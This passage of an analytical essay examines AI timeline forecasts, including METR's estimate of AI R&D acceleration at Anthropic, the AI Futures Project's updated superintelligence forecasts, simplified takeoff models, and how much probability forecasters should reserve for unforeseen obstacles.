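### Forecasts that exclude deliberate slowdowns

In August the group also stated that its forecasts were conditional on AI research going as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had previously implied that the forecasters were allowing for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they had hardly thought about these, and some had been assuming there would be none.

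This condition resembles Chalmers's "absent defeaters" but excludes less. It excludes a ban on training large models and a company's decision to wait, but not a technical obstacle that nobody has thought of, so forecasters still need a reserve for one. Some cases are hard to classify. If a war destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, one could say either that progress was no longer going as fast as feasible or that less had become feasible.

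Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to account for a possible slowdown themselves. Suppose the probability of superintelligence by some date is 50% if nobody deliberately slows the research enough to matter, and the probability that nobody does is 80%. If a deliberate slowdown would rule out that date, the unconditional probability is 40%. The forecasters have good reasons for leaving this out. Whether a government will intervene is a different subject from how fast research can go, and the forecast itself may affect whether one does. Lifland and colleagues used their November update to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make their own condition false. The forecast would then be very hard to score, because nobody could observe how fast the research would have gone without the slowdown.

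### METR's measurement at Anthropic

A report from METR prompted the November update. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

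The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

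METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That reduces the increase from 0.9 to about 0.7, and so the pace from 1.9 to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. The same arithmetic applied to the all-developer figure gives about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed sceptic, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's result is therefore either a large surprise or at the top of the range he expected, depending on which models the index includes.

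Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimated that for the pace to have doubled, software progress must have sped up by a factor of about 2 to 3, because capabilities also depend on computing power. Researchers need computing power for experiments too, and if experiments and labour matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find, so AI must provide more and more help to sustain the faster pace. Her final guess was a factor of about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Obstacles that were already known explain why a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace, and progress has accelerated despite them.

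Outsiders can't check the finding most relevant to the size of a reserve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had unusual access to the research, so its failure to find obstacles ought to be stronger evidence than a similar failure by philosophers. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and Mowshowitz notes that it removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that the public version lacked a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help its competitors.

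A failed search for obstacles should reduce a reserve more if the search was likely to find an obstacle that existed. Readers of METR's public report have little basis for estimating that likelihood, though METR's staff may have one. METR's finding also covers only one year, so it is weak evidence about an obstacle that would appear when AI systems are far beyond human ability.

### The November forecasts

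Five days after METR published, all the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

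The update used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
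| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on information from one company, and several use METR's estimate or the same staff reports, so a single mistake could affect many of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In August three methods had also agreed, and METR's report still surprised the forecasters.

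The last row of the table also has a weakness that Fitelson and Thomason's urn brings out. To filter the simulations, the forecasters threw away nearly all of them and kept the few in which AI research had sped up by the right amount. This is correct Bayesian updating if the true process is somewhere among the simulations. But the August model had given METR's speed-up a probability below 4% even with its most aggressive settings, and so improbable an observation may be better evidence that the true process isn't among them at all. Suppose a forecaster had given a 5% prior to the model being wrong in some basic way, and that a wrong model made a speed-up of this size 30% likely. After METR's report, the probability that the model was wrong would be

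0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.28

These priors are invented, but any similar figures would give the same kind of jump. The forecasters examined several explanations for the model's failure, some involving its parameters and others its structure, but reached no strong conclusions. If the model is wrong, the real date could be earlier or later than February 2027, so finding an error is a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions.

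The forecasters' headline figure of a 35–65% chance leaves between a third and two thirds for everything that could delay or prevent the outcome. They have not divided that remainder between the obstacles they listed and those they did not, so it is hard to tell how much they still reserved for the unknown. They opened the post by saying that it might contain modelling errors because they had written it quickly, but that errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. That is a low estimate of the probability of a flaw, in the sense of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, for an argument that was five days old and based largely on redacted evidence. The forecasters had also revised the model three times in a year.

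Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, draws weaker conclusions from the same report, putting the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction, and that some people are treating 2027 as a baseline when it should be one serious possibility. Small changes in the acceleration of progress make large differences to the date, and the measurements are noisy. Mowshowitz therefore advises against any plan that depends on superintelligence either arriving or not arriving in 2027.

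In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes a different step. After writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, Tadepalli came to think people had inferred too much from them. METR measured how far AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures Model treats an AI that beats experts at everything as one more milestone in the same process, after a superhuman AI researcher, so evidence of faster AI research moves the forecast date for that milestone earlier too. Sceptics deny this link, arguing that progress in other fields may have to wait for data that AI companies can't collect quickly. METR's report does not address whether they are right.

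METR's report raises the probability of the first step in Nielsen's chain of conditional probabilities but does not change that of the second. If a forecaster gave the second step 60%, and the report raised the first from 30% to 60%, the probability of both would rise from 18% to 36%. That probability could not exceed 60%, however fast AI research became.

Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic may have had more computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli considers a likely cause. If so, part of the speed-up would continue only as long as Anthropic kept adding chips.

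### Conservative assumptions in place of a reserve

Instead of adjusting a model's answer, forecasters can make the model itself pessimistic, as nuclear engineers do in a bounding analysis. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. One of the original 33, the rate at which longer tasks become easier or harder for AI to master, could by itself move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

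Kwa's model has one main equation:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it is improving. L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the work doubles their effective labour and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ control how much labour and computing power contribute. The exponent β controls how much harder improvement gets as software gets better. If β is 0.5 and software has become 1,000 times as efficient, the same inputs produce percentage growth about a thirty-second as fast as at the start.

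Kwa conservatively assumed that AI never automates every task, that automated tasks can't substitute for the ones people still do, and that the length of task AI can handle never grows faster than exponentially. One simplification made the forecast less conservative by letting additional computing power compensate more fully for scarce labour. His median date for 99% automation was 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

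Kwa used "a wall" to mean something like growth in chips and staff slowing around 2030, no breakthroughs in how people build AI, and companies running out of useful things to spend resources on. The description is helpful but, like Chalmers's proviso, has no probability attached. Conservative assumptions also protect only against the errors they were chosen for. Kwa assumed that AI had automated a quarter to a half of research work in January 2026. Under his formula, Cotra's tenfold labour estimate corresponds to 90% by the autumn. Even with his fastest setting for automation, going from 50% to 90% would take at least a 27-fold increase in effective compute, which starts out growing about 13-fold a year in his model. If Cotra is roughly right, the cautious choices made the forecast less accurate.

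Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has focused on whether software improvements alone could drive an intelligence explosion once AI does all the research. The central quantity in this work, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if it is below 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and combined it with ranges for the initial speed-up and for how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guessed about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth.

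The fall from 60% to 20% comes from obstacles that Davidson and Houlden could name: diminishing returns and a ceiling on software efficiency. Their evidence on r comes mostly from past efficiency gains, which reduced the computing power a company needs to get the same performance. They adjusted those figures upwards because better software also lets a company do new things with the same computing power. This correction for a known gap favours an explosion, as Lifland's corrections for chip production did. Forecasters can usually think of specific things that would make takeoff faster than their model predicts, but they tend to group things that might make it slower under a general heading such as "unknown mistakes". The experiments on unpacking suggest that forecasters will give the specific items more weight.

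### A wide range of dates

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, keeps a different kind of reserve by giving a wide range of dates. In July 2026 he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval running from about three years to more than a hundred, which puts a tenth of his probability more than a century away. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are for an easier milestone, the automated coder, and assume no deliberate slowdown, so the dates below aren't strictly comparable with his, but the widths of the ranges are still informative.

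| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | About 2029 | 2038 | After 2126 |

The three members of the AI Futures Project differ by about two years in their medians and by forty years in the last column, though they use the same program, share most of their evidence and have worked together closely. They differ mainly in how much probability they give to something going badly wrong with the trend. A reserve for lasting obstacles shows up in that probability, but hardly at all in the medians.

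Ord's distribution is also lopsided. Measured from mid-2026, his early date is a quarter as far away as his median, and his late date is more than eight times as far away as the median. An unlisted obstacle can add decades, but an unlisted breakthrough can remove only the time that is left. A wide range is therefore much less informative about the next few years than about the long run. It also means that even Ord gives superintelligence or something close to it a real chance of arriving soon, and he has not needed to name an obstacle to doubt that it will.

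In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they don't give probabilities. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

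That gap is a listed obstacle, and it bears on METR's evidence, much of which Lorica says concerns tasks with clear answers. If research taste is mostly an open-ended skill, extending past test scores in a straight line would overestimate how good AI will be at it. The recent evidence is mixed. Halstead cited early results in which an AI model matched human experts at research taste, but on tasks with verifiable answers. Kapoor and his colleagues recommend making society more resilient, a policy that doesn't depend on getting the probability right, much as an engineer makes a pipe thicker as a precaution.

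### Judgement and data

None of the forecasters calculated a reserve from a record of past failures. Lifland came closest, because he could compare his earlier manual adjustment with the errors the team later found. But he had only that one case to learn from, and he still chose the new adjustment by instinct.

Halstead's cut from 70% to 60% implies a ratio of added risk to known risk of about 0.4, and his cut from nearly 90% to 80% implies a ratio of about 1.1. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, who propose margins for rockets and reactors, suggest a ratio of about 4 for new technology developed under time pressure. That would reduce Halstead's starting probabilities to 17% and 59%.

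The engineering ratio is probably too high here. The 30% that the model leaves for "no automated coder by January 2030" is mostly ordinary uncertainty about the speed of a trend, while the known risk of losing a rocket comes from a list of faults. There is no obvious reason why unlisted obstacles should matter four times as much as uncertainty about a growth rate. The comparison works better for 2035, when more of the remaining probability consists of things that would stop progress for years. Halstead's ratio of 1.1 for that year is in the range that Benjamin and colleagues recommend for familiar technology under little time pressure, conditions that hardly anybody would say describe the AI industry.

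The model's parameters also include judgements that can move a forecast as much as the reserves do. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had reduced the length of task an automated coder must be able to handle from three years to one, because a newly released model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This was one of four changes that together moved his median about a year and a half earlier, more than the year he had added by hand in December for caution. A forecaster who keeps a reserve can therefore cancel it without noticing by becoming more optimistic about a parameter.

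The group's own errors are the best data on how wrong such a model can be, although there are only two large ones so far. In 2025 the team corrected its first model, and the median moved three to five years later, to about 2032. In November 2026 METR's estimate pointed to faster progress than the corrected model had predicted. If the new forecasts are right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, then the flawed model of April 2025, which gave 2027 or 2028 for automated coding, was more accurate than the better-built model that replaced it. Someone who had set a reserve based on the size of the first error would have moved every date later, shortly before new evidence favored earlier dates.

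## Whether an open list of obstacles makes confident forecasts unjustified

The AI Futures Project forecasts superintelligence on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows the research, while Chalmers's argument assumes that no defeaters occur. People can shorten either claim to "if there is AI, there will be superintelligence", and can use the same words for a forecast with no assumptions. An unlisted obstacle affects each of the three claims differently, so how confident a forecaster can be depends on which one they are making.

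### Three forecasts in the same words

The *obstacle-free* forecast is that superintelligence will follow if nothing prevents it, so its probability is 1 by definition. (Chalmers's argument is not quite this empty, because he defines defeaters narrowly.) The *no-halt* forecast assumes only that there is no deliberate slowdown, as the AI Futures Project does. The *plain* forecast does not assume away any obstacle, so a government ban counts against it as much as a law of nature would.

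To see how much the wording matters, suppose that AI systems can already do all AI research, and ask whether superintelligence will exist within twenty years. The listed technical obstacles have a 0.15 chance of preventing it, and a deliberate halt has a 0.20 chance. One forecaster gives a 0.05 chance that an unlisted obstacle blocks it for the whole twenty years, and another gives 0.30. These figures are invented, and the three risks are assumed to be independent.

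| Forecast | Obstacles it excludes | Unlisted obstacle at 0.05 | Unlisted obstacle at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle-free | All | 1 | 1 |
| No-halt | Deliberate slowdown | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Plain | None | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The no-halt figures are 0.85 × 0.95 and 0.85 × 0.70, and multiplying each by 0.80 gives the plain ones. Someone who mistakes a no-halt forecast of 0.81 for a plain one will be 16 points too confident, and two people who quote 0.81 and 0.65 may agree, because one may be giving a no-halt forecast and the other a plain one. After METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz listed several reasons rapid self-improvement might not follow: somebody could stop the labs, the labs could stop themselves, the estimates could be wrong, or research could hit a bottleneck. The first two are reasons to lower only a plain forecast, while the last two are reasons to lower both kinds.

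The open list is only part of why these forecasts fall short of certainty. Even if both forecasters were sure their lists were complete, the no-halt forecast would be 0.85 and the plain one 0.68, both below 0.9, a reasonable minimum for calling a forecast confident.

The dangers may also not be independent, since an unlisted obstacle that delayed the research would give governments more time to intervene. With the reserve at 0.30, the plain forecast could be as high as 0.60 if a halt happened only where an unlisted obstacle had already blocked progress, or as low as 0.43 if the two never occurred together.

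### The case for doubt

A sceptic can argue that nobody is entitled to the smaller reserve. Nobody can calculate how probable the catch-all hypothesis makes the evidence, so there is no standard way to lower the catch-all's probability. Earlier experts, such as the reactor analysts of 1975, also left out things that later happened. Small doubts also compound over many steps. If a forecaster reserves 3% for the unforeseen at each of ten independent steps, the chance of meeting no unforeseen obstacle is only 74%, before considering any listed obstacle.

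Self-driving cars are a good example for the sceptic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when such cars would arrive. Four could not yet be graded, and the other 27 were all too early. Prototypes had driven well in ordinary conditions, but cars met far more unusual situations on the road than developers had allowed for. The collection isn't a random sample, and Tesla's chief executive made seven of the 27 failed predictions. The missed dates also show only that the technology was delayed, not that it will never arrive.

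### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest that asked how likely AGI was by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called transformative AGI. They took human cost to mean $25 an hour, including any robot body. They divided the event into ten steps, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. The contest's judges had started with estimates from about 10% to 45%.

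The table combines their five ways events could derail progress into one row. The last column shows an invented update that raises the top three steps to 90% and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Step | Their estimate for 2043 | Their estimate for 2100 | Updated estimate for 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Not needed | 90% |
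| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | 90% |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI itself, war, pandemic or depression | 38% | 72% | 38% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% | 7.6% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to reach 0.4%, and none of the steps covers unforeseen obstacles. Adding such a step with a 30% chance of failure would lower the answer only to 0.3%. The low figure comes entirely from named obstacles, so anyone can check it step by step. Three of the steps look much easier now than they did in 2023.

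The step with the lowest probability was running costs. They estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which implied that a human-level AI would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. They expected hardware to become at most a hundred times as efficient within 15 years, far short of the roughly hundred-thousand-fold gain needed, and they were very unsure how much better software could help. Software has helped a great deal. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result three- to sixfold a year. They conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. The prices AI companies charge for reaching a given test score have fallen faster, 5- to 10-fold a year in one analysis and 13-fold in another.

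If the cost fell fourfold each year, it would drop from $1 million an hour to $25 an hour in under eight years. This comparison is loose, because a test score isn't a human worker and nobody knows whether the brain was the right starting point. Genewein and colleagues also warn that more advanced AI may need much more computing power. Even so, the 16% figure is now hard to defend.

Their doubts about learning concerned practice. People learn a trade through repetition, and an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. That may still hold for physical work, but AI has learned programming and much of AI research without decades of practice on the job. Lorica's caveat about tasks with clear answers applies here too, since jobs without clear answers may be harder to learn.

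Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would accelerate its own development before it met their standard. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computer chips helped people design computer chips, but neither led to runaway growth. They thought that research was limited more by money than by brains. METR's report is strong evidence against their forecast that AI would not speed up progress so early, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people. But as in their historical examples, the feedback may not be strong enough to continue without limit, and a doubled pace of progress could level off.

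The updated estimate of 7.6% is nineteen times the original, although it assumes no change in the prospects for robots, chips, wars or regulators. It is also the probability of a broader change than an intelligence explosion, because AI systems might improve one another without cheap robots or enough chips to put AI in every workplace. Removing those two steps raises the estimate to 27%. The 38% chance of avoiding derailment covers twenty years, which they acknowledge is too long if AI arrives sooner. If the risks were spread evenly over the years, the chance for a five-year wait would be 78%. They expected the risks of war and regulation to grow as AI advanced, so the real figure would probably be lower.

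### Whether the argument proves too much

People who catch the 8.15 train every day are right to expect it tomorrow, even though nobody can list everything that might stop it. If an open list of obstacles were enough to make confidence unjustified, people could hardly be confident about anything.

This is a good reply to the claim that an open list *by itself* rules out confidence. But passengers are confident about the train because it has a record. If it arrived on 990 of the last 1,000 working days, that rate already includes the effect of any causes of delay that nobody had listed. Under Laplace's rule of succession, 18 successes with no failures would support a 95% forecast, and 98 would support a 99% forecast. No intelligence explosion has occurred, so there is no comparable record for forecasting one.

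A well-tested theory can take the place of a track record. Astronomers can be confident about an eclipse in the year 2200 because the same theory has predicted so many others. The nearest equivalent in AI is the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Genewein and colleagues call them highly predictive over at least a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. But the laws describe what people get from adding computing power, while an intelligence explosion would involve AI systems designing their successors, probably far outside that range.

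The sceptic also has no record to support a reserve as large as 0.30. Because the list of obstacles is open, a forecaster can't prove that a reserve of 0.05 is enough, but that isn't evidence for 0.30.

### Multiplying many steps

Yudkowsky criticised step-by-step estimates in 2016, calling the usual mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example was a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and concluded that Trump's chance was 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

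Yudkowsky thought that people who reason this way make three mistakes:

- They forget that each later stage matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded. Even those who remember this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their views less than experiencing one.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Sceptics also have a motive to add stages.

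Multiplying the conditional probabilities of several steps always gives the probability that all of them will happen, so any mistake in the result must come from the probabilities or the choice of steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps have a geometric average probability of 58%. That average would have to be 93% for the final answer to be 50%, and someone who has read about overconfidence will hesitate to assign probabilities that high to ten steps.

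They expected the objection and asked in their essay whether their framework was a trick. They replied that they had kept the steps general enough to cover different routes and had adjusted later steps for success at earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster but would also face more risk of war. They also applied the same method to the year 2100 and got 41%, which shows that the method isn't rigged to give tiny probabilities. But they probably still adjusted the later steps too little. A better algorithm often makes AI both more capable and cheaper to run, so success at the algorithm step should have made them considerably more hopeful about costs.

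Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had ignored alternative routes because one route was much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One participant recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used this approach all the time. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that skilled forecasters can multiply steps without being misled.

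Kaufman's estimate also had an "other" category for unlisted ways to fail. A commenter thought its probability was too high. Kaufman pointed to a later version in which he had already removed most of that probability, because long discussions had made him more confident that his list was complete.

Setting aside some probability for unlisted obstacles at every step can go wrong in the same way as the other probabilities. A reserve of 5% at each of ten steps adds up to about a 40% chance of failure if the unlisted obstacles are independent, but only 5% if a single obstacle would appear at every step or not at all. Two forecasters with the same doubt about each step could therefore reach very different total reserves, depending on whether they thought the steps shared an obstacle.

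### Unlisted routes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological development to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. An expert who finds every known path blocked can't rule out another one, and a path that looks clear at first may end at a boulder. These two possibilities don't necessarily cancel out.

Unlisted breakthroughs offset unlisted obstacles of similar probability only when the forecast starts near 50%. In the example, the no-halt forecast was 0.85 before any allowance for unlisted obstacles. If an unlisted breakthrough would bring superintelligence whatever the obstacles, it would need a probability of 0.22 to offset an allowance of 0.05, and 0.63 to offset an allowance of 0.30. For a forecast that started at 0.50, a probability of about 0.05 would offset an allowance of 0.05.

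The same arithmetic is a serious problem for very low forecasts. A 5% chance of an unlisted route to transformative AGI by 2043 would raise the estimate of 0.4% to 5.4%. This reply is therefore a reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction, but it does little to justify keeping a forecast at 90%.

Counting scenarios is no better a way to weigh routes against obstacles. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and suggest that 2/22, or 9%, could be a neutral starting guess. They admit that someone who listed 20 futures with it and two without could equally start at 91%.

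Routes also need to be independent to provide much protection against unknown obstacles. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: using more computing power, inventing new kinds of AI, combining many AI systems into large groups, and having AI improve itself. If each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. But a severe shortage of computing power would probably hold back all four. If there were a 20% chance of an obstacle that stopped all four, and the odds were otherwise the same, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to 75%.

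Unlisted factors that would speed progress have more effect on forecasts of dates, which can be too early or too late, as the AI Futures Project's have been. A forecaster can allow for both kinds of error by widening the range without moving its middle.

### How long an obstacle lasts and whom it stops

An obstacle blocks superintelligence for twenty years only if it appears, lasts the whole period and stops every capable developer. If there is a 0.30 chance that a serious unlisted obstacle appears, a 0.40 chance that it then lasts twenty years, and a 0.50 chance that a lasting one stops everyone, the chance of a block is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06. So a forecaster who says 0.30 and one who says 0.05 may nearly agree, if the first is counting every serious obstacle and the second only those that block. A forecaster whose 0.30 is already the probability of a block can't reduce it again in this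 way.

This reply supports a more confident forecast, but 0.50 is probably too low for the last factor, the chance that a lasting obstacle stops every developer. An obstacle that lasts for decades is more likely to come from the problem itself than from one company's mistake, and an obstacle in the problem itself affects everybody. Developers also depend on the same suppliers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that the sanctions following a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. If the last factor were 0.90, the chance of a block would be about 0.11.

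The length of the forecast also matters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate rises from 0.4% for 2043 to 41% for 2100, partly because most wars, pandemics and depressions would be over in time for AI research to recover. When a critic suggested that the brain might be too complex to simulate, Chalmers similarly allowed more time, giving until the end of this century for simulating individual brain cells, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for a body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but three centuries leave far more time to recover from setbacks than a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 does.

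### Help from AI, and evidence of acceleration

In an intelligence explosion, large numbers of AI systems would help look for ways around technical obstacles, which people previously had to find on their own. AI has already helped with one listed obstacle, diminishing returns, because its contribution to research has so far grown enough to maintain the faster pace.

This makes it more likely that people will overcome obstacles that more thought can solve. It helps less if researchers must wait for a long experiment or a new factory, and not at all if the obstacle is that AI stops getting better at research. AI systems could also become an obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a delay, partly because a very capable AI might warn people to slow down. If people took that advice, the delay would count against a plain forecast but not a no-halt one.

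The acceleration at Anthropic is also a reason to reduce the reserve, but only for obstacles that would already have slowed research. Suppose a forecaster divides a reserve of 0.30 equally between early obstacles, which would hold back AI research from the start, and late ones, which would matter only when AI was much more capable. Suppose also that the acceleration had a probability of 0.1 if there was an early obstacle and 0.5 otherwise. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of an early obstacle falls from 0.15 to 0.03, and that of a late one rises from 0.15 to 0.17. The total reserve falls to 0.20, and the no-halt forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.68 if the listed obstacles stay at 0.15. More evidence of the same kind could not reduce the reserve below about 0.18.

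The forecaster would need evidence from later stages to reduce the probability of an unlisted obstacle further. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in natural systems usually slows well before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when this will happen to AI research. They recommend tracking quantitative indicators of how far AI has automated research. Adding even one estimate to the current evidence can change a forecast. Lifland and colleagues' model predicted later dates when they required it to match an estimate of AI's contribution in May as well as the one for November.

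The replies about duration, help from AI and observed acceleration can all justify a smaller reserve for unlisted obstacles. If they reduced it from 0.30 to 0.07, the no-halt forecast would rise from 0.60 to 0.79, still short of 0.9 because the listed obstacles account for 0.15. The objections to multiplying many steps and the possibility of unlisted routes don't justify such a reduction. They apply to any extreme forecast, whether 0.4% or 99%.

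### How much confidence a decision needs

Chalmers's case for studying the singularity required a probability much lower than 0.9. When some critics called the singularity a distraction from more important subjects, he replied that even a 1% chance of one in the next century would be a good reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. Both plain forecasts in the example, 0.48 and 0.65, are far above 1%, so the open list affects how much attention the subject deserves but gives little reason to ignore it.

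The size of the reserve matters more for expensive decisions. Suppose a government could take a precaution that would save $50 billion if superintelligence arrived within twenty years and nothing otherwise. If the precaution costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile when the probability of arrival is above 2%, so both forecasters would support it. If it costs $30 billion, the probability must be above 60%, so the forecaster at 65% would support it and the one at 48% would not.

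Some of the practical advice does not depend on a precise probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats a wide range of arrival dates for powerful AI as plausible, including dates before 2030, so it recommends an "anytime" approach to safety that developers could put in place if powerful AI arrived soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends spending on things that would be useful in many scenarios, such as governments' ability to evaluate AI systems. It advises against waiting for experts to agree, since they may not do so until events settle the question, and it warns that some preparations would take too long if the shortest forecasts are right.

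People who expect nothing to happen soon can also be too confident. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were "fairly" certain that the basic problems of keeping AI under control would not become urgent within twenty years, and that there was therefore time to work on them. That conclusion depends on the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 being about as low as their estimate of 0.4%. If their argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, and the probability in that case were 20%, the method that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used for physics disasters would give an overall probability of 2.4%. This is above the 1% that Chalmers considered enough to justify serious work.
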